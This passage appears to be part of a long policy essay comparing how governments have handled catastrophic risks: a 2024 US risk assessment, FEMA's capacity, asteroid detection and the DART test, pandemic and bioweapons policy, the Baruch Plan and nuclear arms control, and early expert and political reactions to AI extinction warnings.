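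The assessment came out at the end of October 2024, about ten months late. RAND wrote it for the department and announced it in *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024). It covers six threats: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, pandemics, severe climate change and supervolcanoes. Willis and colleagues concluded that the overall risk had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing over the next decade. Human activity drives the increase, while the danger from asteroids and volcanoes stays about the same. They also warned that AI could make several of the other threats worse.

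Congress asked for numbers, but it allowed officials to omit estimates that were not "reasonably feasible and credible" for a given threat. For AI and all-out nuclear war, which have no past cases to count, the assessment mostly describes the risk in words. Without numbers for those two, nobody can add up the risks into a meaningful 30-year total.

That caution is reasonable, given how widely forecasters disagree. But it means that a budget official who wants to repeat Shulman and Thornley's calculation has no official figure to use. The next assessment is not due until December 2033, which is a long time to wait for an update on AI.

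It is harder to tell whether the annex and the exercise followed, because the law does not require officials to publish the annex. FEMA has been in a poor position to do the work. *FEMA Workforce* (2026), by Congress's auditors at GAO, reports that the agency withdrew its strategic plan in May 2025 because, according to an internal memo, the plan's goals had no connection to the White House's priorities. FEMA meant to write a new plan that summer but still had none in July 2026. More than 4,300 people, about 17 per cent of the workforce, left in the 2025 fiscal year. In the year to January 2026, the agency lost 58 of its roughly 100 most senior managers.

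The auditors were writing about hurricanes and floods, so the link to the catastrophic-risk law is an inference. FEMA's duty under that law remains even without a strategic plan. But the annex needs experienced planners, and FEMA was stretched even before the cuts. After two hurricanes hit the south-east within a fortnight in 2024, only 4 per cent of its main field staff were available to go elsewhere. The law requires FEMA to plan for a disaster in which most of the country needs help and no state can provide it.

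### Asteroids

In 1994 fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left marks larger than the Earth. The magazine Astronomy (2025) says the impacts alerted Congress to the danger. In 1998 Congress ordered NASA to search for asteroids more than a kilometre across, which are big enough to cause a global catastrophe. Astronomers then knew of about 200, a fifth of the total. In 2005 Congress also told NASA to find 90 per cent of all objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. One of those could destroy a city or devastate a region.

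To estimate how many asteroids remain undiscovered, astronomers count those in one part of the sky and work out how many they must have missed. The table uses the counts in NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025).

| Size of asteroid | Found | Estimated still to find | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 kilometre | 874 | 50 | 95% |
| Over 140 metres | 11,373 | 14,000 | 45% |

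The search for the largest asteroids has made people safer, even though no one has deflected any of them, because it showed that most of the danger people had reason to fear in 1998 did not exist. Once astronomers find an asteroid, they can calculate its path, and they know of no large one that is likely to hit the Earth in the next century.

The second search is far behind. The share of its target asteroids found rose from 24 per cent in September 2014 to about 45 per cent in April 2025, according to an audit by NASA's Office of Inspector General, *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). In ABC News' *Asteroid Day marks a decade of planetary defense progress* (2026), Bruce Betts, chief scientist of the Planetary Society, which promotes space exploration, blames a lack of sensitive telescopes. At the recent rate, the search would take another 30 years,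 according to the Planetary Society's *NEO Surveyor, protecting Earth from dangerous asteroids*.

NASA's answer is NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will detect asteroids by their heat. It should find dark asteroids and those that approach from the direction of the Sun, where ground telescopes can hardly look. A funding shortage delayed the planned launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised the cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. The launch could come as early as September 2027, according to NASA's *NEO Surveyor*. The telescope would then need 10 to 12 years to complete the survey, so NASA would meet its 2020 target in about 2040 or a little before.

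The gap matters because some asteroids still pass close to the Earth before astronomers detect them. In June 2020 astronomers discovered an object between 50 and 200 metres across only after it had passed closer to the Earth than the Moon is. The auditors say an impact would have released as much energy as 200 million tons of TNT.

NASA must tell the White House, Congress and other agencies if an object more than 10 metres across has at least a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. In January 2025, the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit in December 2032 passed that threshold, and NASA notified them and the United Nations. By February, further observations had reduced the chance to almost zero.

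NASA has also shown that it can push an asteroid off course. In September 2022 it crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a harmless body 170 metres wide that circles a larger asteroid about every 12 hours. Engineers chose a pair so that telescopes on Earth could measure the result by timing the smaller one's orbit. The crash shortened that orbit by 33 minutes. The Statesman's *NASA confirms DART probe’s crash into asteroid successfully changed its course* reports that NASA had said beforehand it would count a change of 73 seconds as a success.

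The spacecraft's own momentum would have accounted for only about seven of those minutes, according to *Orbital period change of Dimorphos due to the DART kinetic impact* (2023). Most of the push came from rock that the crash threw out, much as a gun recoils when it fires. In a later study described by NASA, researchers found that the crash also changed the time the pair takes to circle the Sun by 0.15 seconds. A change that small can be enough to prevent a collision if it is made decades ahead, but is far too little with only months left.

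The DART test cost $330 million, according to CBS News' *NASA confirms DART probe's crash into an asteroid successfully changed its course*. It proved that crashing a probe into an asteroid can change its course, but The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that no country had a way to deflect an asteroid if astronomers found one on a collision course.

The programme is also fragile. In May 2025 one full-time civil servant was overseeing NASA's planetary defence office, the same number that NASA's Office of Inspector General had criticised in 2014. In *Assessing NASA's Strategy to Protect Earth from Hazardous Asteroids and Comets*, the auditors add that NASA expects funding to drop sharply after 2027 and has planned no further missions to find or deflect asteroids after NEO Surveyor. In 2025 the White House proposed cancelling a mission to Apophis, an asteroid taller than the Empire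 State Building that will pass within 20,000 miles of the Earth in April 2029.

Asteroid defence has therefore succeeded mostly against objects large enough to threaten human survival. The smaller objects that NASA has yet to find could kill a great many people but could not end civilisation. Asteroids also pose one of the smallest existential risks. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about one in a million over the next century, compared with 3 per cent for engineered pandemics.

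### Pandemics

American spending on biosecurity rises after each outbreak and then falls. After someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress gave states $940 million in a single year to prepare their health departments for emergencies. By 2023 the yearly grant was $735 million, less than half as much after adjusting for inflation. In December 2014 Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency money for Ebola. In February 2016 President Obama asked for $1.9 billion to fight the Zika virus. Congress took until September to grant $1.1 billion, and in the meantime officials moved leftover Ebola money to Zika.

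The same happened with COVID-19 on a larger scale. Congress approved more than $4 trillion to help the country through the pandemic, but far less to prevent another. In September 2021 the White House published a plan to spend $65.3 billion over seven to ten years on faster vaccines, better tests and early warning. Spread over ten years, that is about a fifth of what Shulman and Thornley would spend on pandemics. In 2022 President Biden asked for $81.7 billion over five years, but Congress approved neither amount.

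Congress created a pandemic office in the White House in December 2022, the same month it passed the catastrophic-risk law. The next year, as part of a deal on the national debt, it took back more than $25 billion in unspent COVID money.

In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services moved to cancel $11.4 billion in pandemic-era grants to state and local health agencies, arguing that the pandemic was over. Some states won court orders to keep their money. In August the department ended 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million, saying that such vaccines protect poorly against infections of the nose and throat. Many scientists disagreed. Even if the department was right about those infections, the decision sets back a technology that is valuable against new pathogens, because manufacturers can redesign an mRNA vaccine for a new virus within weeks.

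In the defence-in-depth model, money that arrives after an outbreak pays for response but does nothing for prevention. Even the response suffers, because laboratories and factories take years to build and staff take years to train. A health department that hires people for an emergency and dismisses them two years later has to rebuild its staff for the next one.

Prevention depends partly on the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has a yearly budget of around $2 million. Ord observed in *The Precipice* that this was less than an average McDonald's restaurant spends. The body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, by contrast, employs about 500 people and sends inspectors to chemical plants around the world.

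The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and without them it could do little to stop Soviet violations. After joining, the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of workers. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, but President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

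Several years of talks on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention ended in 2001, when the United States withdrew its support. Biological weapons are harder to inspect for than missiles or nuclear fuel. A laboratory that makes vaccines uses much the same equipment as one that makes weapons, a dangerous stock of bacteria can fit in a freezer, and evidence can be destroyed in hours. Companies also fear that inspectors would learn their trade secrets. Even so, frequent visits would make a secret programme the size of the Soviet one much harder to hide. In 2022 the treaty's members set up a working group to look at verification again. It must finish by the next review conference, which is due by the end of 2027.

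No inspection system would reach a small group working outside any government's control. Companies that make DNA to order can partly address this by checking each customer and sequence, so that nobody can simply buy the genes of a dangerous virus. Such checks cost little compared with vaccines, but they work only if nearly all suppliers take part, since a buyer who is refused can try another company or country.

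Governments have tried to agree in advance on what they will owe one another in natural outbreaks. The World Health Assembly, where the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) meet, adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 after more than three years of talks. In a committee vote the day before, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against, and 11 abstained.

Under the central bargain, countries quickly share samples and genetic sequences of new pathogens, and manufacturers who use them provide benefits in return. In a pandemic, participating companies would make 20 per cent of their vaccines, medicines and tests available to the WHO, at least half of that as a donation. Poorer countries wanted such a promise because rich ones had bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccines.

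The Assembly left the details of this exchange to an annex and asked negotiators to finish it by the Assembly's May 2026 meeting. They had to settle which companies must take part, how much those companies would pay, and how to trace who had used a given sequence. Countries may sign the agreement only once the Assembly has adopted the annex, and the agreement takes effect only after 60 countries have ratified it. The United States, home to many of the largest drug companies, announced in January 2025 that it was leaving the WHO and took no part in the final talks.

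Even once in force, the agreement would not let the WHO order a country to close its borders, impose vaccination or admit inspectors. Its value depends on whether governments keep their promises during an emergency, when they will be under great pressure to put their own citizens first.

### Why asteroids were easier

Having a single agency in charge may be one reason for the progress on asteroid defence, but it helps only if somebody can tell whether the agency has done the job. NASA has led on asteroids since the 1990s, and Congress knows whom to blame for a missed target. But the 2023 national strategy also gives roles to 16 other bodies, and NASA assigned very few people to the work. FEMA and its parent department are just as clearly in charge of the catastrophic-risk law, but they have achieved less.

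Being able to count the hazard seems more important. Because astronomers can estimate how many asteroids exist, Congress could order NASA to find 90 per cent of them, and auditors could show how far short it had fallen. NASA used a critical audit from 2014 to justify setting up its planetary defence office in 2016, and after another in 2020 it committed money to NEO Surveyor. The catastrophic-risk law contains no figure for how much safer the country should become, so nobody could write a similar audit of it.

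Biosecurity could borrow part of this approach. In 2021 the Group of Seven rich democracies endorsed the aim of having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. For COVID-19, the first approval of a fully tested vaccine came 326 days after the virus's genome was published. A government can use drills to measure its progress towards 100 days. But this would only measure how good the defence is. It wouldn't show how much danger remains, and nobody can count the engineered pathogens that someone might release.

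No country gains from neglecting asteroid defence. In July 2026 China announced plans for its own warning system, including spacecraft that would watch for asteroids coming from the direction of the Sun (Jones, 2026, *China announces plan to build early-warning system for dangerous asteroids*). If Chinese astronomers find a dangerous object before NASA does, Americans are safer too. By contrast, a government that keeps its promise not to develop biological weapons has to worry that a rival is breaking the same promise, a problem that also affects arms control between nuclear powers. Similar distrust could arise in asteroid defence if an object were too large or too close for a spacecraft to push aside. NASA's auditors list nuclear explosions in space among the possible methods, and few governments would want a rival to practise them.

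Asteroid defence is also cheap and places almost no burden on anyone. NASA's entire asteroid observation programme had a budget of $41 million in 2025, while Shulman and Thornley's pandemic measures would cost about $30 billion a year, roughly 700 times as much. At NASA's level of spending, one country can afford to protect everyone without waiting for others to pay their share. Finding asteroids also harms no industry, so no company lobbies against it, whereas rules on dangerous research or DNA sales restrict what scientists and firms may do.

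Supervolcanoes are a useful test of these explanations. No rival gains from an eruption either, and geologists can estimate how often one happens, but no government has a programme to prevent eruptions because nobody knows how to. Astronomers, by contrast, already had working telescopes when Congress set them a target for finding asteroids. Many defences against engineered pandemics also exist already, but an attacker can study them and look for a pathogen that gets past them.

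## Nuclear weapons: how a threat to humanity became a matter of national security

Nuclear arms control requires rivals to overcome their distrust of each other, a problem that asteroid defence mostly avoids. On 14 June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the United States offered to put its atomic bombs under international control. Bernard Baruch presented the offer at the United Nations as "a choice between the quick and the dead". By 1959 the United States and the Soviet Union together had more than 10,000 nuclear warheads. Scholars of international relations have tried to explain how governments came to treat a danger to everyone as a contest between nations.

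### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Securitisation is the process by which someone presents an issue as a threat to survival and others accept that it justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other members of the "Copenhagen School" of security studies developed the idea in the 1990s. The process has four steps.

1. Someone with authority, such as a president, declares that something threatens the survival of a thing worth protecting. That thing is usually the state.
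2. The speaker proposes a way out that breaks the normal rules of politics.
3. The people whose consent the speaker needs, such as legislators, voters or generals, accept the claim.
4. Measures that nobody could have justified before become possible. Examples include lockdowns during COVID-19, detention without trial for terrorist suspects, and the American war in Vietnam.

E-IR, a website for students of international relations, compares the declaration to making a promise or naming a ship, where saying the words performs the act. But if the audience does not accept the declaration, the speaker has only attempted to securitise the issue.

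The number of deaths does not determine what counts as a security threat. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay criticising Leopold Aschenbrenner's writing on AI and national security, gives the example of a coal plant whose smoke kills ten people a year across the border. Nobody would expect the neighbouring country to bomb the plant, but many would expect that country to bomb a launch site in the same place if a missile fired from it killed five people.

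Some scholars think the theory pays too little attention to whether a threat is real. Lewis-Jones, in *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity’s Survival*, agrees with the political theorist Rita Floyd that only a real threat to survival can justify exceptional measures. On that view, a government should be able to show that the danger exists before it asks for unusual powers.

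Buzan and Wæver (2009) introduced the term "macrosecuritisation" in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* for cases where the thing to be protected is larger than a state, because their earlier theory had mostly dealt with states and similar groups. Humanity is the largest such thing, but there are others. During the Cold War, each side claimed to be defending a whole way of life, and that claim absorbed many smaller conflicts. Buzan and Wæver noted that appeals on behalf of all humankind had "rarely been able to compete" with appeals on behalf of nations and blocs.

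### Why great powers fail to protect humanity

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023, studied that weakness. *Existential Security* (Sears, 2020) argued that security policy should aim at the survival of humankind, and warned that treating threats to that survival as matters of national security could make them worse. In his doctoral dissertation, he asked why states so rarely take exceptional action against threats to all of humanity.

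Sears argues that because no world body has the authority to speak and act for humanity, the great powers decide how to respond to the danger. They can see it as a technology that threatens everyone, in which case all countries should restrain themselves, or as an enemy getting ahead, in which case the nation needs more weapons. Rival great powers tend to take the second view because they fear each other more than they fear the technology. Sears thought the outcome depended on how stable the balance of power was, which domestic groups had the most influence, and what leaders believed about the threat.

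Sears compared ten attempts at macrosecuritisation. According to *Against Aschenbrenner*, he counted four as at least partly successful: those on nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, nuclear winter and the ozone hole. The other six concerned international control of atomic energy, a ban on nuclear weapons, global warming, the "climate emergency", biodiversity loss and AI. By his definition, an attempt fails if a credible speaker warns of a threat to humanity and offers a way to survive it, but states do not respond strongly enough to "reduce or neutralize the danger".

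Whether an attempt counts as a success depends largely on the standard used. He counts the ban on biological weapons among the partial successes, though the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) applies a stricter standard and concludes that no attempt concerning nuclear weapons or climate change has yet succeeded.

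The theory also risks being circular. If the great powers agree that a danger threatens humanity and comes before everything else, they are already close to acting on it, so saying that attempts fail for lack of agreement explains little. The theory explains more if it can trace the lack of agreement to the balance of power, domestic groups and leaders' beliefs. The earliest of the three cases Sears examined in depth was the attempt to control the atomic bomb.

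### The plan to give up the bomb

The idea of putting nuclear weapons under international control predates the first bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the Manhattan Project and start negotiating, because he expected an arms race otherwise. That September, senior American science officials Vannevar Bush and James Conant advised that other countries could catch up within four years. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces what became of these warnings.

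After Hiroshima, proposals that would once have seemed naive won support at the top of the American government, though not always out of concern for humanity. Secretary of State James Byrnes, who had taken a hard line towards Moscow, began to favour cooperation after finding that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

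Byrnes then asked a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to work out an American position. Its expert consultants, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspectors alone could not keep countries from building bombs. They proposed that no country should do the dangerous work at all. As *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* describes it, an Atomic Development Authority would control the world's entire supply of uranium and thorium from the mine onwards. The authority would also run every plant that could contribute to a weapon, and give countries fuel for power stations in a form that they could not turn into bombs. (The consultants believed such fuel was possible, but it is not.)

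The consultants also planned for the scheme's possible failure. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that if governments seized what was on their soil, none would have a large lead. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages and could keep making them until the authority was in place.

President Truman chose Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him, and gave him the power to change it. Baruch's version would have returned mining and refining to private companies. He wanted swift punishment for any country that broke the rules, possibly including atomic attack, and insisted that no member of the Security Council could veto it. As a first step, the Soviet Union would have to allow a survey of its resources, while the United States gave up little. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, objected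 that the Soviets had only two cards to play, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium, and that Baruch was asking them to show both before the United States decided whether to continue the game.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. A treaty would ban atomic weapons and require countries to destroy their bombs within three months of taking effect. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. The United States, the only country with bombs, would therefore have disarmed before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not building its own.

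In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Since the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, its abstention amounted to a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe think that by mid-1946 the American and Soviet governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

Much of this fits Sears's account. American officials called the bomb "the winning weapon" and expected to keep their monopoly for many years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union had too little good uranium and compared its industry to an oxcart and America's to an automobile. A wartime joke in Washington was that the Russians could not deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Stalin had committed himself to building one as soon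 as he saw what the Americans could do. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb.

But some obstacles would have remained even if both leaders had put humanity first. Disarmament has to happen in stages, and each stage exposes one side more than the other. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have revealed a great deal about Soviet defences to a hostile power. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan had more than enough reasons to fail, and that only very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or a more equal balance of power, might have saved it. 1946 is therefore a poor test of Sears's theory. Rivalry, the difficulty of inspection and Stalin's own wishes would all have produced the same result, so we cannot tell from this case how much the competing accounts of the danger mattered.

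Uchaev and Kvartalnov offer another explanation, which they also apply to the climate talks of 1987 to 1992. They argue that states are built on the assumption that they will last indefinitely, so a warning that humanity's time may run out implies that the system of sovereign states has to change. Officials resist that conclusion by treating the danger as something people can live with forever. This may describe how many officials thought, but it implies that states would fail to agree whether or not the great powers were rivals. It therefore explains less well than Sears's theory why states sometimes do agree.

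### Why the bomb stayed

By the 1950s few people still doubted that nuclear war could be a global catastrophe. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears's work to explain why governments kept the weapons anyway.

Part of the explanation is what scholars of technology call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, governments can change course easily, but they do not agree on how dangerous it is. By the time they agree, so much depends on the technology that changing course is hard. In 1945 and 1946, leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control or even a world government. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time the danger was widely accepted, armed forces, industries and alliances depended on the bomb, which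 made it hard to give up.

Florian Rabitz, a political scientist at Vilnius University, makes a similar argument about new technologies in general. In his view, cooperation is hardest at the start, when countries are uncertain about the effects and some are far more capable than others. These problems ease with time, but by then societies have organised themselves around the technology, which limits what an agreement can change.

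The other part of the explanation is deterrence, the practice of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. Nuclear deterrence is supposed to make major wars rarer, but if it fails, the war will be far worse. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, calls it a "front-loaded good" because people alive now enjoy most of the benefit, while much of the expected harm falls on later generations. Each generation in turn has the same reason to leave things as they are. People may also think a nuclear war quite likely and still not expect one soon, as with other disasters too rare to learn from.

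Martin Hellman's upper estimate of the risk of an American–Russian nuclear war is 0.5 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of war is only 2 per cent during a president's four-year term but 92 per cent over five centuries. Because the risk in any one term is small, each president could leave disarmament to the next, but if they all did, war would almost certainly come eventually.

Rendall writes that catastrophe is inevitable in the long run, which is true if the yearly risk never falls close to zero. But at 0.02 per cent a year, the bottom of Hellman's range, it would take about 3,500 years for the cumulative chance of war to reach 50 per cent. Nobody can say whether states or nuclear weapons will exist by then.

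The 2026 article suggests that other technologies, possibly including AI, could follow the same path. Its clearest example is a plan to cool the Earth by spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere. This might reduce the harm from global warming for decades, but if a war or pandemic interrupted the spraying while greenhouse gases were still building up, temperatures could soar.

### Whether deterrence has kept the peace

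Defenders of deterrence can reply that governments did protect humanity, though not in the way the scientists wanted. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a full-scale war with each other, despite more than forty years of rivalry and a close call over Cuba in 1962. If the bomb prevented a third world war, treating it as a matter of national security saved tens of millions of lives.

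The long peace is weaker evidence for nuclear deterrence than it looks. If, without nuclear weapons, wars between great powers broke out at random about once every fifty years, there would still be a one in five chance of getting through the 81 years since 1945 without one. The memory of the Second World War, growing trade and the lack of a disputed border between the superpowers may also have helped keep the peace. Nuclear weapons have not prevented all fighting between countries that own them. Soviet and Chinese troops clashed on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought a limited war in 1999.

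War games give some idea of how deterrence might fail. *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) cites a series of 15 games about a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. Three ended in a large nuclear exchange, with hundreds of millions of casualties. The games show how people trying to win a conventional war can come to see using nuclear weapons as better than losing. The one-in-five rate is not an estimate of the real risk, because players have less to fear than real leaders.

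Even if deterrence works, it may not be worth the risk. The Second World War killed about 70 million people. If deterrence prevents a war of that size every fifty years, it saves an average of 1.4 million lives a year. But it also carries the risk of a nuclear war that kills 5 billion people, the number Shulman and Thornley use. The expected deaths from such a war equal the lives saved when its yearly risk is 0.028 per cent. Across Hellman's range of risks, the expected deaths run from slightly fewer than the lives saved to 25 million a year.

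This calculation counts only people alive when the war happens, so it is also relevant to the lock-in argument. If the yearly risk is much above 0.03 per cent, the expected harm from deterrence outweighs the benefit for each generation as well as for its descendants. Governments would then be keeping the weapons because they misjudge the risk, care mainly about their own citizens, or see no safe way to disarm. Deterrence benefits each generation in turn only if the risk is very low.

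### Agreements between rivals

Rivalry does not always defeat attempts to protect humanity, since countries agreed to several nuclear treaties during the Cold War. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Public alarm had helped persuade them to negotiate. An American test in 1954 had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died, and researchers later found radioactive strontium from such tests in children's teeth.

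The negotiators had wanted to ban all tests, but they could not agree on how to detect explosions underground. The Soviet Union would accept two or three inspections a year on its territory, and the United States asked for at least seven. The treaty therefore banned only the tests that each country could detect from outside the other's borders. Both countries went on testing new warheads underground, where about three-quarters of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history have taken place. The treaty protected people from fallout but did little to slow the arms race. A treaty banning all tests opened for signature in 1996, but it has never taken effect because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so.

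The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 went further. Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. This is one of the clearest successes in the record, though Sears counts it as a partial one. But Washington and Moscow could support the treaty without putting humanity above their own security. Neither wanted more nuclear powers to worry about, and the treaty let them keep their arsenals in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. Critics see this as an example of security for humanity serving the powerful. American promises to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan also gave those countries less reason to build their own bombs.

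Smaller states have sometimes gone further than great powers in restricting nuclear weapons. Mexico led the effort for a 1967 treaty that keeps these weapons out of Latin America. More than seventy countries have joined a 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons altogether, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has signed it.

The cuts after 1986 are the hardest development to reconcile with the idea of lock-in. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads that year and has about 12,000 now. In 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Gorbachev also accepted American inspectors at Soviet missile sites, which Stalin would not have done. The inspection problem that helped defeat the 1946 plan therefore depended partly on who was in charge. This supports Sears's claim that leaders' beliefs matter, although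 Gorbachev also needed to save money.

Most of the reductions came after 1989, as the rivalry ended, which Sears would also expect. But governments mainly scrapped weapons they no longer thought they needed. No major nuclear power gave up deterrence, and the remaining warheads could kill hundreds of millions of people. So the practice of deterrence is much more locked in than the number of weapons.

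### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and given each side the right to inspect the other. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The 1987 missile treaty had collapsed in 2019. *Framing the Bomb* treats that collapse as the start of a "Third Nuclear Age", with more rival powers and fewer agreements between them.

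Russia had offered to keep to New START's main limits for a time after the treaty expired. The US government said it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *How the American "Best" Became the Enemy of the Good* (2026), and six months after the expiry the two governments were not talking. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said negotiations should have begun "yesterday" because they would be long and technical, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

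Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) explains that China's smaller arsenal is a central obstacle to a three-way treaty. China had about 600 warheads in 2025, while the United States and Russia each had around 4,000 available to their armed forces. Freezing all three arsenals at their current levels would keep China in a weaker position, while equal limits would either let China build thousands more warheads or require the other two to cut far below what they think they need. Negotiators could aim for rough equality between two countries, but when there are three, each has to consider that the other two might side against it.

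In November, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The same month, the American ambassador to NATO said that a treaty including all the nuclear powers was possible, RIA Novosti reported in *US Allows for a New Arms Limitation Treaty* (2026). The United States, Russia and China now plan to hold talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

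The three leaders also repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Reagan and Gorbachev had used those words in 1985, two years before they agreed to destroy missiles. The leaders of five nuclear powers, including Russia, used them again in January 2022. Seven weeks later, Russia invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats. A government can sign the statement without giving anything up, so an exchange of data on warheads or a return of inspectors would be much better evidence that the three governments mean to limit their arsenals.

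### What high priority achieved

Nuclear weapons have attracted the laws, enormous budgets and, at times, mass public movements that advocates of the priority claim want for existential risk in general. Public pressure helped to end tests in the atmosphere, and diplomacy helped to keep the number of nuclear states far below what Kennedy feared. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, though luck may be part of the reason. But governments spent most of the money on the weapons themselves. Fear of nuclear war led scientists to campaign for international control, but it also convinced governments that they needed larger arsenals than their enemies had. Public concern about a danger does not determine which of these responses a government will choose.

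The gains have also depended on relations between the great powers. Treaties that took years to negotiate lapsed or collapsed once those relations worsened, and their associated expertise and inspection practices are hard to rebuild. The agreements that worked best gave each government something it wanted for its own security and a way to check that the other side was complying. Lewis-Jones, who wants to replace deterrence with a different world order, concedes that protecting humanity will succeed only if states come to see it as part of their own national security.

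## Artificial intelligence: from expert warnings to government decisions

Like the atomic scientists of the 1940s, many of the people who build advanced AI have warned that their work could destroy humanity. A non-profit organisation in San Francisco published the best-known warning, a single sentence, on 30 May 2023. By late 2026 heads of government were debating the danger at the United Nations. Their governments had passed very few laws about it, and some leaders had concluded that, because AI is so powerful, their own country should build it faster.

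### The 2023 statement

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories to a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They include the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed. Other signatories include Martin Hellman, the engineer who estimated the risk of nuclear war, and several professors at Chinese universities. No leader of Meta had signed by the time of publication.

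The statement's modest aim, according to the preface quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), was to "open up discussion", because people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, compared the moment to the years before the first atomic bomb and said that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risks of nuclear war. That is a generous account, since governments had rejected international control of the bomb.

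The statement was easy to sign because it was short. It contains no probability, proposed measure or indication of who should act, so a government that accepted it would still have had to choose a policy. Someone could sign it and favour a ban on advanced AI, more money for research, or building the most powerful systems first in the hope of making them safe. All three company heads went on to build much more capable models. The statement did open up discussion, and most American voters agreed with its wording when pollsters read it to them.

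### September 2026

In the second week of September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and that people in the industry sincerely believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, then put the risk of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). Hinton called a figure of 10 per cent "not unreasonable". Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

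These figures are far above the AI specialists' median of 3 per cent by 2100 in the 2022 forecasting tournament. But they are personal judgements from people who chose to speak publicly.

On 10 September reporters asked President Trump whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied. He worried instead that the United States would end up in "a very bad position" if it lost the race to build AI. He put the American lead over China at about a year.

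UN Secretary-General António Guterres took the opposite view on 16 September, when he named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He was using "existential" loosely, since few researchers would count inequality as a risk of extinction or permanent collapse. He also warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied".

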